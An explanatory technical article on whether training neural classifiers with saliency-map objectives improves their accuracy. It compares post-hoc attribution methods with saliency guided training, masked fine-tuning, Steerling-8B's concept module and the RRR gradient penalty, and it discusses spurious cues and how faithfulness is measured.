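# Does Training for Interpretability Improve Classifier Accuracy? Trained Saliency Maps Compared with Post-Hoc Maps

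## Maps computed after training and maps shaped by training

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a film review, to one of a fixed set of classes. The strongest classifiers for images and text are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. People can't tell from reading the weights why a network classified one photograph as "dog" and the next as "wolf". A saliency map partly explains a classification by scoring how much each pixel, word or other feature of the input matters to the classifier's output. For images, people usually view the scores as a heat map over the picture.

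Some researchers compute post-hoc maps from a trained classifier without changing its weights. Others make the map part of training, hoping the classifier will rely more on the object, such as a cow, and less on the background, such as the grass behind it. Studies that train with maps often report higher accuracy as well as better maps, though the gains are far from uniform, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel observe in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026). Much of the disagreement arises because researchers test on different images.

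### The classifier, its loss and its scores

Write $f_\theta$ for a network with weights $\theta$. Given an input $x$, the network computes a raw score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}.$$

Training looks for weights that make an average loss small over $n$ labelled examples:

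$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big).$$

The usual loss is the cross-entropy, $\mathcal{L} = -\log p_{y}(x)$, where $p_{y}(x)$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class $y$. The loss is zero when this probability is one and grows without limit as it approaches zero. The backpropagation algorithm computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, and training adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation can also compute derivatives with respect to the input pixels, and most saliency maps are made from these.

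Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the top-scoring class is correct. Results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, often appear as top-1 error (one minus accuracy) and top-5 error (the share of inputs whose correct class is not among the five highest-scoring classes). Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. If 5% of scans contain a tumour, a classifier that labels every scan healthy is 95% accurate, but its F1 score for tumours is zero. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of tumour predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of tumours that the classifier detects). AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some tests of saliency maps also report an "AUC", but it is the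 area under a different curve and does not measure accuracy.

### Three maps of a finished classifier

The simplest post-hoc map is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate it with a linear classifier, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, where $I$ is the image as a long list of pixel values. There the size of each entry of $w_c$ measures the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, with coefficients

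$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The saliency of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is the absolute value of its entry in $w$ or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value over the three colour channels. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. The method requires only a classifier trained on image labels, so nobody has to annotate bounding boxes.

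A gradient measures how tiny changes in a feature would affect the output, which is not quite the same as how much the feature contributed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. The function climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the map would show the feature as irrelevant, although it accounts for the entire rise in output from 0 to 1.

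Their alternative, integrated gradients, needs a baseline $x'$ that represents the absence of signal, commonly a black image. It adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, with $x'=0$ and $x=2$, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the feature a score of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores of all features sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

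Mathematical axioms do not determine a single correct map. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that a few reasonable axioms single out integrated gradients. After counterexamples to the uniqueness claims appeared, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) supplied new sets of axioms under which the method is unique, in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. But other rules satisfy other axioms. Take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$. Integrated gradients credit the whole output to $x_1$, while Shapley–Shubik, a rule from the economics of cost sharing, gives each variable half. Two defensible maps of the same function can therefore disagree, and a "better map" need not involve any change in the classifier.

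Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. It applies to convolutional networks, whose later layers produce feature maps: small grids that register where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first average the gradient of the class score over each feature map $A^k$, a grid with $Z$ cells, to get a weight for that map, and then add the maps up:

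$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Grad-CAM's ReLU discards cells that count against the class. For VGG-16, a standard image network, the result is a 14 × 14 grid, which is then enlarged to the size of the picture. It highlights a region, whereas an input gradient highlights scattered pixels. Grad-CAM runs on most convolutional networks without modification, while its predecessor, CAM, required changes to the network that cost some accuracy.

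### What stays fixed and what can move

All three methods take $\theta$ as given, so computing a map cannot change the network's predictions or its accuracy. A comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues illustrates this. They ran three post-hoc methods on one VGG-16 and used the maps to draw boxes around objects. The top-1 error for the boxes ranged from 56.51% to 70.92%, but the classification error was 30.38% in every case because the network was the same.

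A post-hoc map can still lead to a more accurate classifier if a person acts on it. The same researchers trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 search-engine images per class, but it was only 82% accurate on test images. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and 78% of the doctors in the training images were men while 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the class sizes constant, a retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set. The gain came from the new data and the retraining, and the researchers used the maps only to work out where to look for the fault.

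Simonyan and colleagues closed their 2013 paper with a plan to bring saliency maps into learning itself. The general recipe that later work settled on adds a term to the loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}\big(f_\theta(X), Y\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}}\big(\xi(f_\theta, X, Y), \tilde{E}\big).$$

Here $\xi$ is a method for computing a saliency map, $\tilde{E}$ is the map that a person would like to see, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) also lists a term that has no human target and favours maps with some desirable form. Any such term, or a constraint on the architecture with the same purpose, is an interpretability objective. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training, while $\lambda > 0$ generally changes the best weights and therefore the predictions. The formula does not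 determine whether the new predictions will be right more often.

Added losses of this kind do not change the network's architecture. Some need only class labels. For example, *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) masks the pixels with the smallest gradients and penalizes the network if its output changes. Others penalize saliency outside annotated regions, which are boxes or outlines that a person has drawn around the relevant part of each input.

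An alternative is to build the map into the architecture. The network computes a weight for each location in the image and multiplies its internal features by those weights, which also serve as a saliency map. A bad map directly lowers accuracy because the network uses the weighted features to classify the image.

Another approach is to train two networks together. A selector chooses which features to keep, and its selection serves as the map. A predictor classifies from the kept features alone.

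An explainer network also learns from data, but it learns to produce maps for a classifier whose weights stay frozen. Its maps are therefore post-hoc, and training it cannot change the classifier's accuracy.

| | Post-hoc map | Trained map |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | None for the classifier; an explainer, if there is one, has its own | Prediction loss plus an interpretability objective, or prediction loss under an architectural constraint |
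| What may change | The map only | Weights, architecture or both, and with them the predictions, the accuracy and the map |
| Cost | One backward pass per map for input gradients and Grad-CAM; 20 to 300 gradient computations for integrated gradients | Extra work throughout training; for Ismail and colleagues, twice the memory and about 75 seconds per pass through the data instead of 24 |
| Needs | A finished classifier, trained on labels only | Labels only for some methods, annotated regions for others |

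The extra training time in the right-hand column is needed only once. Ismail and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Training with their method took a little over three times as long in total, including slightly more passes through the data (124 against 118).

### Two meanings of a better map

Localization is how much of a saliency map falls inside the annotated region. A common measure, the pointing game, counts how often a map's most salient pixel lands in the region. Another, relevance mass accuracy, is the fraction of total saliency inside the region. Both compare the map with a region drawn by a person, and neither takes the classifier's behaviour into account.

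A saliency map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the classifier's output depends on. Researchers usually estimate faithfulness with removal tests, which delete or restore features in order of saliency and record how the output changes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

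Faithfulness and localization can conflict. If a classifier recognizes cows by the grass, a faithful map highlights the grass and localizes the cow poorly. Relying on context is not always a mistake, either. Sundararajan and colleagues point to a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients also highlight the leaf, which would lower the map's score on a measure based on bounding boxes.

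*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to sort 3,064 brain-scan images from 233 patients into three tumour types, with and without an added loss. The loss favours Grad-CAM maps that shift with the image when it is flipped or cropped. With it, localization improved, as the pointing game score rose from 27.24% to 36.02% and relevance mass accuracy from 11.17% to 18.01%. But of three removal tests, one favoured the network trained with the added loss, one favoured the network trained without it, and one was a tie.

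Accuracy rose from 93.63% with the ordinary network to 94.87% with the new one, but Akter and colleagues decline to call this an improvement. The standard deviation across the five splits of the data was 1.91 points for the ordinary network and 1.56 for the new one, and they used only one random seed. The result for pituitary tumours is more informative, because the ordinary network classified 94.87% of them correctly even though its most salient point fell on the tumour only 7.13% of the time. Earlier work had found that parts of the image outside the tumour can predict the tumour type in this dataset, so the network may not have needed the tumour much, although the experiment does not establish that.

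### Two cues and two kinds of test data

The scans show how spurious cues can complicate any claim about accuracy. A spurious cue, such as the background of a photograph, predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. It also works on matched test data, which come from the same distribution as the training data. In shifted test data, some cues relate to the label differently.

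Suppose there are two equally common classes and two cues. The object cue points to the correct class for 85% of images. The background cue does so for 95% of images in training, and the two cues err independently. Both are right for 0.85 × 0.95 = 80.75% of images and both are wrong for 0.75%. In the remaining 18.5% they conflict. The background is right in 14.25 of those 18.5 points, which is 77% of the conflicts, so a classifier that minimizes its errors should follow the background whenever the cues disagree. When they agree there is nothing to decide. Its answers are therefore the background's answers in every case, and it scores 95% on matched test data. (Independence matters less than it seems to. With two classes, the cue that is right more often overall also wins more of the conflicts, however the errors overlap.)

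Now train a second classifier to ignore the background, perhaps by penalizing saliency outside the object. It scores 85% wherever the object cue keeps its reliability. Whether it is an improvement depends on how often the background is right in the test data:

| Background cue right in test data | Follows the background | Ignores the background | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (matched) | 95% | 85% | −10 points |
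| 85% | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| 50% (uninformative) | 50% | 85% | +35 points |
| 10% (mostly reversed) | 10% | 85% | +75 points |

The two classifiers are equally accurate when the background is as reliable as the object, at 85%. Neither classifier changes from row to row, so one researcher could report that the new training lowers accuracy by ten points and another that it raises accuracy by thirty-five, using the same two networks.

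Trained networks behave much like this. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes Colored MNIST, a test of telling handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so predictions based on the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one half of the training data, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test data. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% on the test data. The same kind of network trained on grey images got 73.5% and 73.0%, respectively. Removing colour therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points in the training environments and raised it by about 56 points on the test data.

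Results on photographs are less clean but point in the same direction. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes and separated the foregrounds from the backgrounds. Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached roughly 40 to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. A network trained on foregrounds pasted onto random backgrounds was 17.3 points more accurate than an ordinary one on test images of that type, but less accurate on the original photographs, though some of that loss may be due to the cutting and pasting. In the two examples shown, its saliency maps also highlight more of the foreground. Changing the data changed both the accuracy and the maps without any interpretability objective, so when the two improve together, there is reason to be cautious about crediting such an objective.

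Dembinsky and colleagues added such objectives, using synthetic images of clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds. They controlled how often a coloured patch, the background or an overall tint matched the class. As this spurious cue grew stronger, their ordinary network became more accurate on matched data and less accurate on data where the cue was random. Several of the objectives that helped on the random-cue data left accuracy on matched data unchanged or reduced it. When the training data had no spurious cue, the objectives produced no noteworthy improvement.

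The two-cue example fixes the reliability of the object cue at 85%, but a real network has to learn that cue from a limited number of images and may learn it badly. Xiao and colleagues found that networks with higher accuracy on ordinary photographs also tended to lose less when the background changed, which would be odd if networks differed only in which fixed cue they used. If training with a saliency map raised the reliability of the object cue from 85% to 96%, the classifier that ignores the background would be more accurate by one point, even on matched data. Gains on matched test data are therefore possible, but they have to come from learning the useful features better, not just from dropping an informative cue.

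## Training on partly masked inputs

A network may learn the useful features better if some of the others are missing during training. A simple way to do this is to mask part of each input by overwriting it with uninformative values, which requires no annotated regions. Masking also helps researchers who test saliency maps by removing features from the input. If a network has trained only on intact inputs, its output may change in these tests because the altered input is unfamiliar, as well as because information is missing. Training with masks makes inputs with missing features familiar to the network.

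### One step of saliency guided training

The input gradients of an ordinary network can fluctuate sharply when the pixels change only slightly, which makes its saliency maps look speckled. Ismail and colleagues kept the existing saliency methods and changed the classifier. Their saliency guided training repeats four steps for every batch of examples:

1. The network classifies the input $X$, and backpropagation computes the gradient of the output with respect to each feature.
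2. The $k$ features with the lowest gradient values receive replacement values, which gives a masked copy $\tilde{X}$.
3. The network classifies the masked copy.
4. The weights move in the direction that lowers a loss with two terms:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(X_i), y_i\big) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(X_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(\tilde{X}_i)\big)\Big].$$

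The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the intact input. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two outputs, which is zero when they are the same and grows as they move apart:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_c P_c \log\frac{P_c}{Q_c}.$$

Suppose there are two classes, the first is correct, and $\lambda = 1$. The network outputs (0.8, 0.2) for the intact input and (0.6, 0.4) for the masked copy. The cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.8 = 0.223$. The divergence is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.092$, so the loss is $0.223 + 0.092 = 0.315$.

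Training could bring the loss down to 0.223 by making the network output (0.8, 0.2) on the masked copy too, so that its output no longer depends on the masked features. It could also remove the divergence by making the network less confident on the intact input, with an output of (0.6, 0.4) for both. But the cross-entropy would then be 0.511, and the total loss would be higher than if both outputs were left unchanged, unless $\lambda$ were above about 3.1. Ismail and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ in all their experiments.

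The loss uses the label only for the intact input. For the masked copy, the target is the network's own prediction on the intact input, whether right or wrong. This limits what the method can do about spurious cues. If a network recognizes cows by the grass, the grass pixels tend to have large gradients and escape the mask. The second term is then small as long as the network still predicts "cow" from the grass alone, and nothing else in the loss favours using the animal instead.

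A feature with a low gradient may also matter, as in the earlier example of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=2$. If a mask replaced the 2 with 0.5, the output would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the training would penalize the network for that change. The training therefore pushes the network to stop relying on low-gradient features, including some that were useful. It makes the classifier fit the map at least as much as the reverse, so accuracy could in principle rise or fall.

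The replacement values depend on the kind of data. For images and time series, they are random numbers within the feature's normal range, drawn separately for each colour channel in images. Text is harder, so the researchers tried five options, including deleting the words and substituting random ones, and found that repeating the previous high-gradient word worked best. The share of features to mask also needs tuning. They masked half the pixels in every image dataset, 60 to 80% of the words in the text datasets, and 2 to 90% of the features in the time series.

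### Accuracy with and without the guidance

The experiments covered three kinds of data and several kinds of network, with five training runs for each result. For images, the researchers trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a larger one (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 and VGG-16 on photographs of 260 bird species. For text, they used a recurrent network, which reads a passage word by word, on film reviews, factual claims and pairs of sentences. *Supplementary Materials* (Ismail, Corrada Bravo and Feizi, 2021) lists the test accuracies:

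| Dataset | Test examples | Features masked in training | Standard training | Saliency guided | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10,000 | 50% | 99.4% | 99.3% | −0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10,000 | 50% | 92.0% | 91.5% | −0.5 |
| BIRD (bird species) | 1,350 | 50% | 96.6% | 96.9% | +0.3 |
| Movie Reviews (positive or negative) | 200 | 60% | 88.90% | 89.80% | +0.90 |
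| FEVER (claim supported or refuted) | 6,111 | 80% | 72.34% | 72.55% | +0.21 |
| e-SNLI (how two sentences relate) | 16,429 | 70% | 90.26% | 90.68% | +0.42 |

The largest gain, on film reviews, is about two more reviews classified correctly out of 200, and the gain on birds is four photographs. On the much larger test sets of CIFAR-10 and e-SNLI, the model makes about 50 more errors on CIFAR-10 and 69 fewer on e-SNLI. The accuracy tables give no spread across runs, so it is hard to say whether even these changes exceed the normal variation between training runs. Ismail and colleagues claim only that their method preserves accuracy, and the results support that claim.

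The time series datasets can't show a gain in accuracy because networks trained the ordinary way make almost no errors on them. The researchers trained four kinds of network on ten synthetic datasets with 100 test examples each. Of the 40 combinations of network and dataset, the standard networks scored 99% in 12 and the guided networks in one, and both scored 100% in the rest.

All three text results improved, which might be a mild regularizing effect, meaning that masking discourages the network from fitting the quirks of its training examples. Other researchers had already blanked out random squares in photographs for this purpose. Comparing saliency guided training with masking the same number of features at random would show whether the gradients contribute anything, but the accuracy tables don't include that comparison. They also cover only test data that matches the training data,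 so they don't show what effect the method has when a spurious cue changes.

### Cleaner maps for more computation

Saliency guided training changed the maps more than the accuracy. On MNIST, Ismail and colleagues blacked out pixels from most to least salient and plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed. If the map is faithful, accuracy should collapse early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For input gradients, the area was 3360.4 with standard training and 1817.6 with saliency guided training. They ran the test only on MNIST, where the black background is known to be uninformative, because removal tests are less reliable when the replacement value is unfamiliar to the network.

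A third network, trained in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned with the guided loss, had an area of 2258.8. Fine-tuning achieved about 71% of the improvement from guided training throughout.

The text experiments used two measures. Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted class's probability falls when the highest-scoring words are removed (higher is better), and sufficiency is how much it falls when only those words remain (lower is better). On film reviews, comprehensiveness for the input gradient rose from 0.200 to 0.240, and sufficiency improved from 0.042 to 0.013. On FEVER, the differences were at most 0.001. The sufficiency result is not very surprising, because the loss trains the network to keep its answer when low-gradient words are missing. The network may well depend less on those words as a result, but sufficiency is close to what the training optimizes.

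The synthetic time series provide a more independent check because the researchers placed the informative features themselves. For a convolutional network, guided training raised the precision of all six saliency methods tested. For Transformers, precision fell for five of the six. The supplement describes recall for Transformers as improved, but in the main paper's averages it fell for four of the six methods. Training with this loss evidently doesn't always improve the maps, even when accuracy is near 100% with or without it.

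Guided training roughly tripled the training time on CIFAR-10, mostly because each batch requires computing an extra gradient to choose the mask and then classifying the masked copy as well. Fine-tuning an existing network took 70 epochs (passes through the data), a little over half as many as guided training from scratch. Ismail and colleagues suggest fine-tuning for datasets as large as ImageNet, though they did not train on one that large.

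### Making "absent" a familiar input

Masks can also be chosen at random, without using a saliency map during training. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, train text classifiers this way to make removal tests fair.

The starting model is RoBERTa, which learned about language by predicting hidden words. Models of this kind have a special mask token that stands for a hidden word, but in training it usually replaces only 12 or 15% of the text. Fine-tuning on intact labelled text can then make the network lose what it learned about the token. A removal test hides anywhere from none to all of the words, so most of its inputs are unlike anything in training. An older remedy is to delete the words and retrain the network, but that takes a lot of computation, and the resulting score describes the retrained network rather than the one being explained.

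Masked fine-tuning changes only the training examples. Half of every batch stays intact. For each example in the other half, the procedure draws a masking rate $r$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and hides each word with probability $r$. This hides a quarter of the words in a batch on average, but the network trains on everything from lightly masked texts to completely blank ones. Masked examples keep their labels. When every word is hidden, only the length of the text remains, so the best prediction is roughly the most common class.

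Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa, with 125 million and 355 million weights, on 16 datasets, using five random seeds. On intact text, masked fine-tuning did as well as ordinary fine-tuning, and slightly better on some tasks, probably because masking regularizes the model. The smaller models reached 94% accuracy on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and 87% accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. For most of the 16 datasets, the researchers report F1 instead of accuracy.

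On completely masked text, ordinary fine-tuning did worse than always guessing the most common class. Such text contains no information about the class, so performance below that baseline must come from the unfamiliarity of the input. Masked fine-tuning, which leaves half of each batch intact, reached the baseline. Masking every training example also fixed the problem, but it lowered performance on intact text and often made training unstable.

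On two artificial question-answering tasks, bAbI-2 and bAbI-3, however, the larger network sometimes failed to converge with masked fine-tuning, in up to three of five runs. The average over all datasets excludes these runs. The researchers suspect the cause was their settings, which they had reused unchanged from natural-text tasks. Masked fine-tuning also needed up to about twice as many epochs, although each epoch takes no more computation than usual because there is no mask to compute from gradients.

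Because the networks had trained on missing words, the same researchers could compare post-hoc maps by masking words in order of saliency, recomputing the map after every tenth of the text. They scored each map by how much faster performance fell than under random masking. On the same trained SST-2 classifiers, the input gradient scored 12.2 and a signed version of integrated gradients scored 31.8. Leave-one-out, which masks one word at a time and records the change in output, scored 51.6. The gradient multiplied by the input scored −3.7, so its ranking was worse than a random one. Part of the spread comes from the sign, because a signed map lets researchers mask the words that support an answer and leave those that oppose it. Without signs, leave-one-out dropped to 16.6 and integrated gradients to 13.7.

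It is harder to establish whether masked fine-tuning makes the saliency maps more faithful. The obvious experiment would compare removal test results with those from an ordinary network, but the test isn't valid on an ordinary network, which is why masking was used. The experiments do support the claim that a classifier can learn to handle missing words without performing worse on intact text. Since the loss doesn't include a saliency map, any gain in accuracy has to come from the masking.

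### Two conditions for a faithful map

Ismail and Madsen later worked together at Guide Labs, a company that trains language models with interpretability built in. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend masking from fine-tuning to the entire training of a model with 8 billion weights, Steerling-8B. It is a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked positions, a block of 64 at a time. In training, a random share of the text disappears and the network predicts the missing tokens (words or pieces of words):

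$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} -\log p_\theta(x^i \mid x_{\text{masked}})\right],$$

where $M$ is the set of masked positions. This is the familiar cross-entropy, with the 100,281 entries of the model's vocabulary as the classes.

The paper defines faithfulness by two conditions. The first, agreement, requires that a map predict what happens when someone intervenes on the input. If masking a word changes the raw score of an output by $\Delta S$, and the map alone implies a change of $\widehat{\Delta S}$, then

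$$|\Delta S - \widehat{\Delta S}| \le \xi$$

for some chosen tolerance $\xi$. Say a map gives the word "not" a score of 2.0 towards the class "negative", and the tolerance is 0.2. If masking the word lowers the class score by 1.9, the map passes. If the score falls by only 0.4, it fails.

The second condition, validity, requires that the network was trained on inputs altered in this way. Otherwise, a map could correctly predict how the network responds to inputs that are meaningless to it.

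Post-hoc methods may meet both conditions on a particular network, but ordinary training does not ensure it. An input gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so it predicts the effect of removing a whole word only if the network is close to linear over that distance, and the usual loss does not reward linearity. Methods that replace words with zeros or random tokens make a large change, but they have the validity problem. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs add that two networks with the same accuracy can produce contradictory maps for the same input, so a map may partly reflect which network training happened to produce.

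This is a good argument against trusting a post-hoc map without checking it, but a weaker one against post-hoc maps in general. RoBERTa's leave-one-out maps are also computed after training, and they are valid because masked fine-tuning prepared the network for partly masked inputs.

Masking provides validity but not agreement. Steerling-8B scores input words using integrated gradients with the mask token as the baseline. This is a more sensible baseline than a row of zeros because the mask token appears constantly in training. However, the points between the mask and the real word are blends of the two, which never appear in training. Completeness doesn't guarantee agreement either, because it fixes the sum of the scores and not the effect of each word. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients give $x_2$ no credit, yet setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the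 output from 1 to 0. The four interpretability measures that the team tracks as its models grow all concern concepts, so none of them tests agreement for input words.

### What the concept module costs

The other half of Steerling-8B is its use of concepts, which most of the scaling results are about. A concept module just before the output layer splits the network's internal state into three parts: a weighted sum of labelled concepts such as "gradient descent" or "sarcasm", a weighted sum of unlabelled concepts, and a remainder. The output layer is linear, so the score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. By construction, changing one concept's contribution at that point changes the score by the same amount.

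An automated system assigned more than 33,000 labelled concepts to the training text, and there are three times as many unlabelled ones. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B*, puts the module's share of the model's predictions at over 84%, and the later paper gives 87.6% after further training. Both figures include the unlabelled concepts, so neither measures the share that a person could put into words.

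To measure how much the module hurts performance, the team trained two kinds of language model, each with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. One was the diffusion model, and the other was autoregressive, meaning that it predicts the next token from the preceding ones, as most language models do. Guide Labs' web summary, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes the penalty as "a fixed offset, not a growing tax". It reports that both versions improve at the same rate as computing power grows, with a small constant gap between them.

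In the paper's fitted curves, ten times the compute lowered the best achievable loss by 12.9% for the plain autoregressive models and by 14.9% for those with the interpretability module. For the diffusion models, the figures were 11.5% and 15.3%. The team reasonably rejects the extrapolation that the interpretable models improve faster and would eventually overtake the others. The concept library is the same size in every model, so the module makes up about 89% of the weights in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling-8B, which puts the small models at a disadvantage. The experiments show no sign of a penalty that grows with scale. They provide less evidence about the size of the gap at 8 billion weights, because the team did not train a model of that size without the module. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from the small models.

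None of this measures how much masking hurts performance. The diffusion models with and without the module both train on masked text, so any such effect cancels out when they are compared. Comparing the diffusion models with the autoregressive ones wouldn't isolate it either, because the two kinds of model process text differently and the researchers estimate their losses differently.

Before instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. Steerling-8B is almost 16 points below the best of them and about 11% below the mean in relative terms, consistent with the paper's "within approximately 10%". After instruction tuning it was further below the mean, averaging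 33.6% on six tests against 45.4% for five peers. These peers date from 2023 to early 2025 and are well behind current models. They were also trained on different data, and Steerling-8B was trained on little mathematics or code in its main run, so one can't attribute the gap to interpretability or rule it out as a cause.

All of these figures come from the company that built the model. They are losses and benchmark scores for a language model, so they are indirect evidence about classifiers of photographs or film reviews.

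The clearest evidence on masking comes from a mistake in the main training run, where the typical share of masked text rose gradually from 20% to 80%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, began to fall around the time the share passed half. The team then continued training from the final checkpoint in two separate runs of 10 billion tokens each. MMLU accuracy rose from 29.8% to 41.6% when masking rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, but with rates around 80% it fell to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was slightly higher with heavy masking (35.5%) than with evenly spread rates (32.8%). In the RoBERTa experiments, performance on intact text similarly suffered when every training example was masked, but held up when half of each batch was left whole.

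## Penalizing saliency outside human-marked regions

Saliency guided training can do little about a spurious cue that the network already uses. A person looking at the photograph knows that the cow matters and the grass doesn't, and can record this by drawing a box. A joint loss brings the box into training by adding a localization term to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}.$$

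The localization term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$, measures how poorly the saliency map fits the annotated region. Most saliency maps are computed from derivatives, so each training step must compute second derivatives, which takes extra computation. The network uses the bounding boxes only during training. Images without a box can still contribute to the classification term, which helps because drawing boxes is expensive.

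### Shrinking the gradients of irrelevant features

Drucker and Le Cun penalized large input gradients in 1992 to help networks generalize, but they did so for every feature alike. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalized only the gradients of features that a person had marked as irrelevant. Their loss, known as RRR, is for a single example

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRR}} = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k + \lambda \sum_d \Big(A_d\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \sum_k \log p_k\Big)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

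Here $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $A_d$ is 1 if feature $d$ should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights. RRR doesn't reward large gradients on the relevant features, because a high-confidence prediction should barely change when those features change slightly, and because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be.

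The sum of log probabilities looks odd, but a two-class case shows why it might work better than the probability itself. Let $s$ be the difference between the two raw scores and $p$ the probability of the first class. Then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p(1-p)\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = (1-2p)\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}.$$

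At $p = 0.99$, the factor multiplying $\partial s/\partial x$ is 0.0099 for the probability and −0.98 for the sum of logs. A penalty on the probability's gradient would therefore almost vanish for a confident network, however much its score depended on the background. The factor for the sum of logs is zero at $p = 0.5$, but training moves most examples away from there. Ross and colleagues chose the sum of logs simply because it performed best.

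They tested the loss on a variant of MNIST with a small grey square in one corner of each image. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. The ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test data. With a penalty on gradients inside the square, test accuracy rose to 96%, the same as that network's accuracy on plain MNIST. If the shade had still indicated the digit in the test data, the ordinary network would presumably have stayed near 99.6%, and the penalty would have appeared to reduce accuracy slightly.

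Accuracy also improved in an experiment without any shift. Ross and colleagues made tiny coloured images in which either of two rules gave the right class: whether the four corners were the same colour, or whether three pixels in the top row all differed. Ordinary networks always learned the corner rule. When the loss penalized saliency everywhere except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training examples, compared with almost 10,000 without annotations. Marking the right region seems to greatly reduce the data needed, at least on a task this simple. But when the loss penalized saliency in the corners instead, the network had to learn the top-row rule, and its accuracy was lower than without annotations until it had enough examples.

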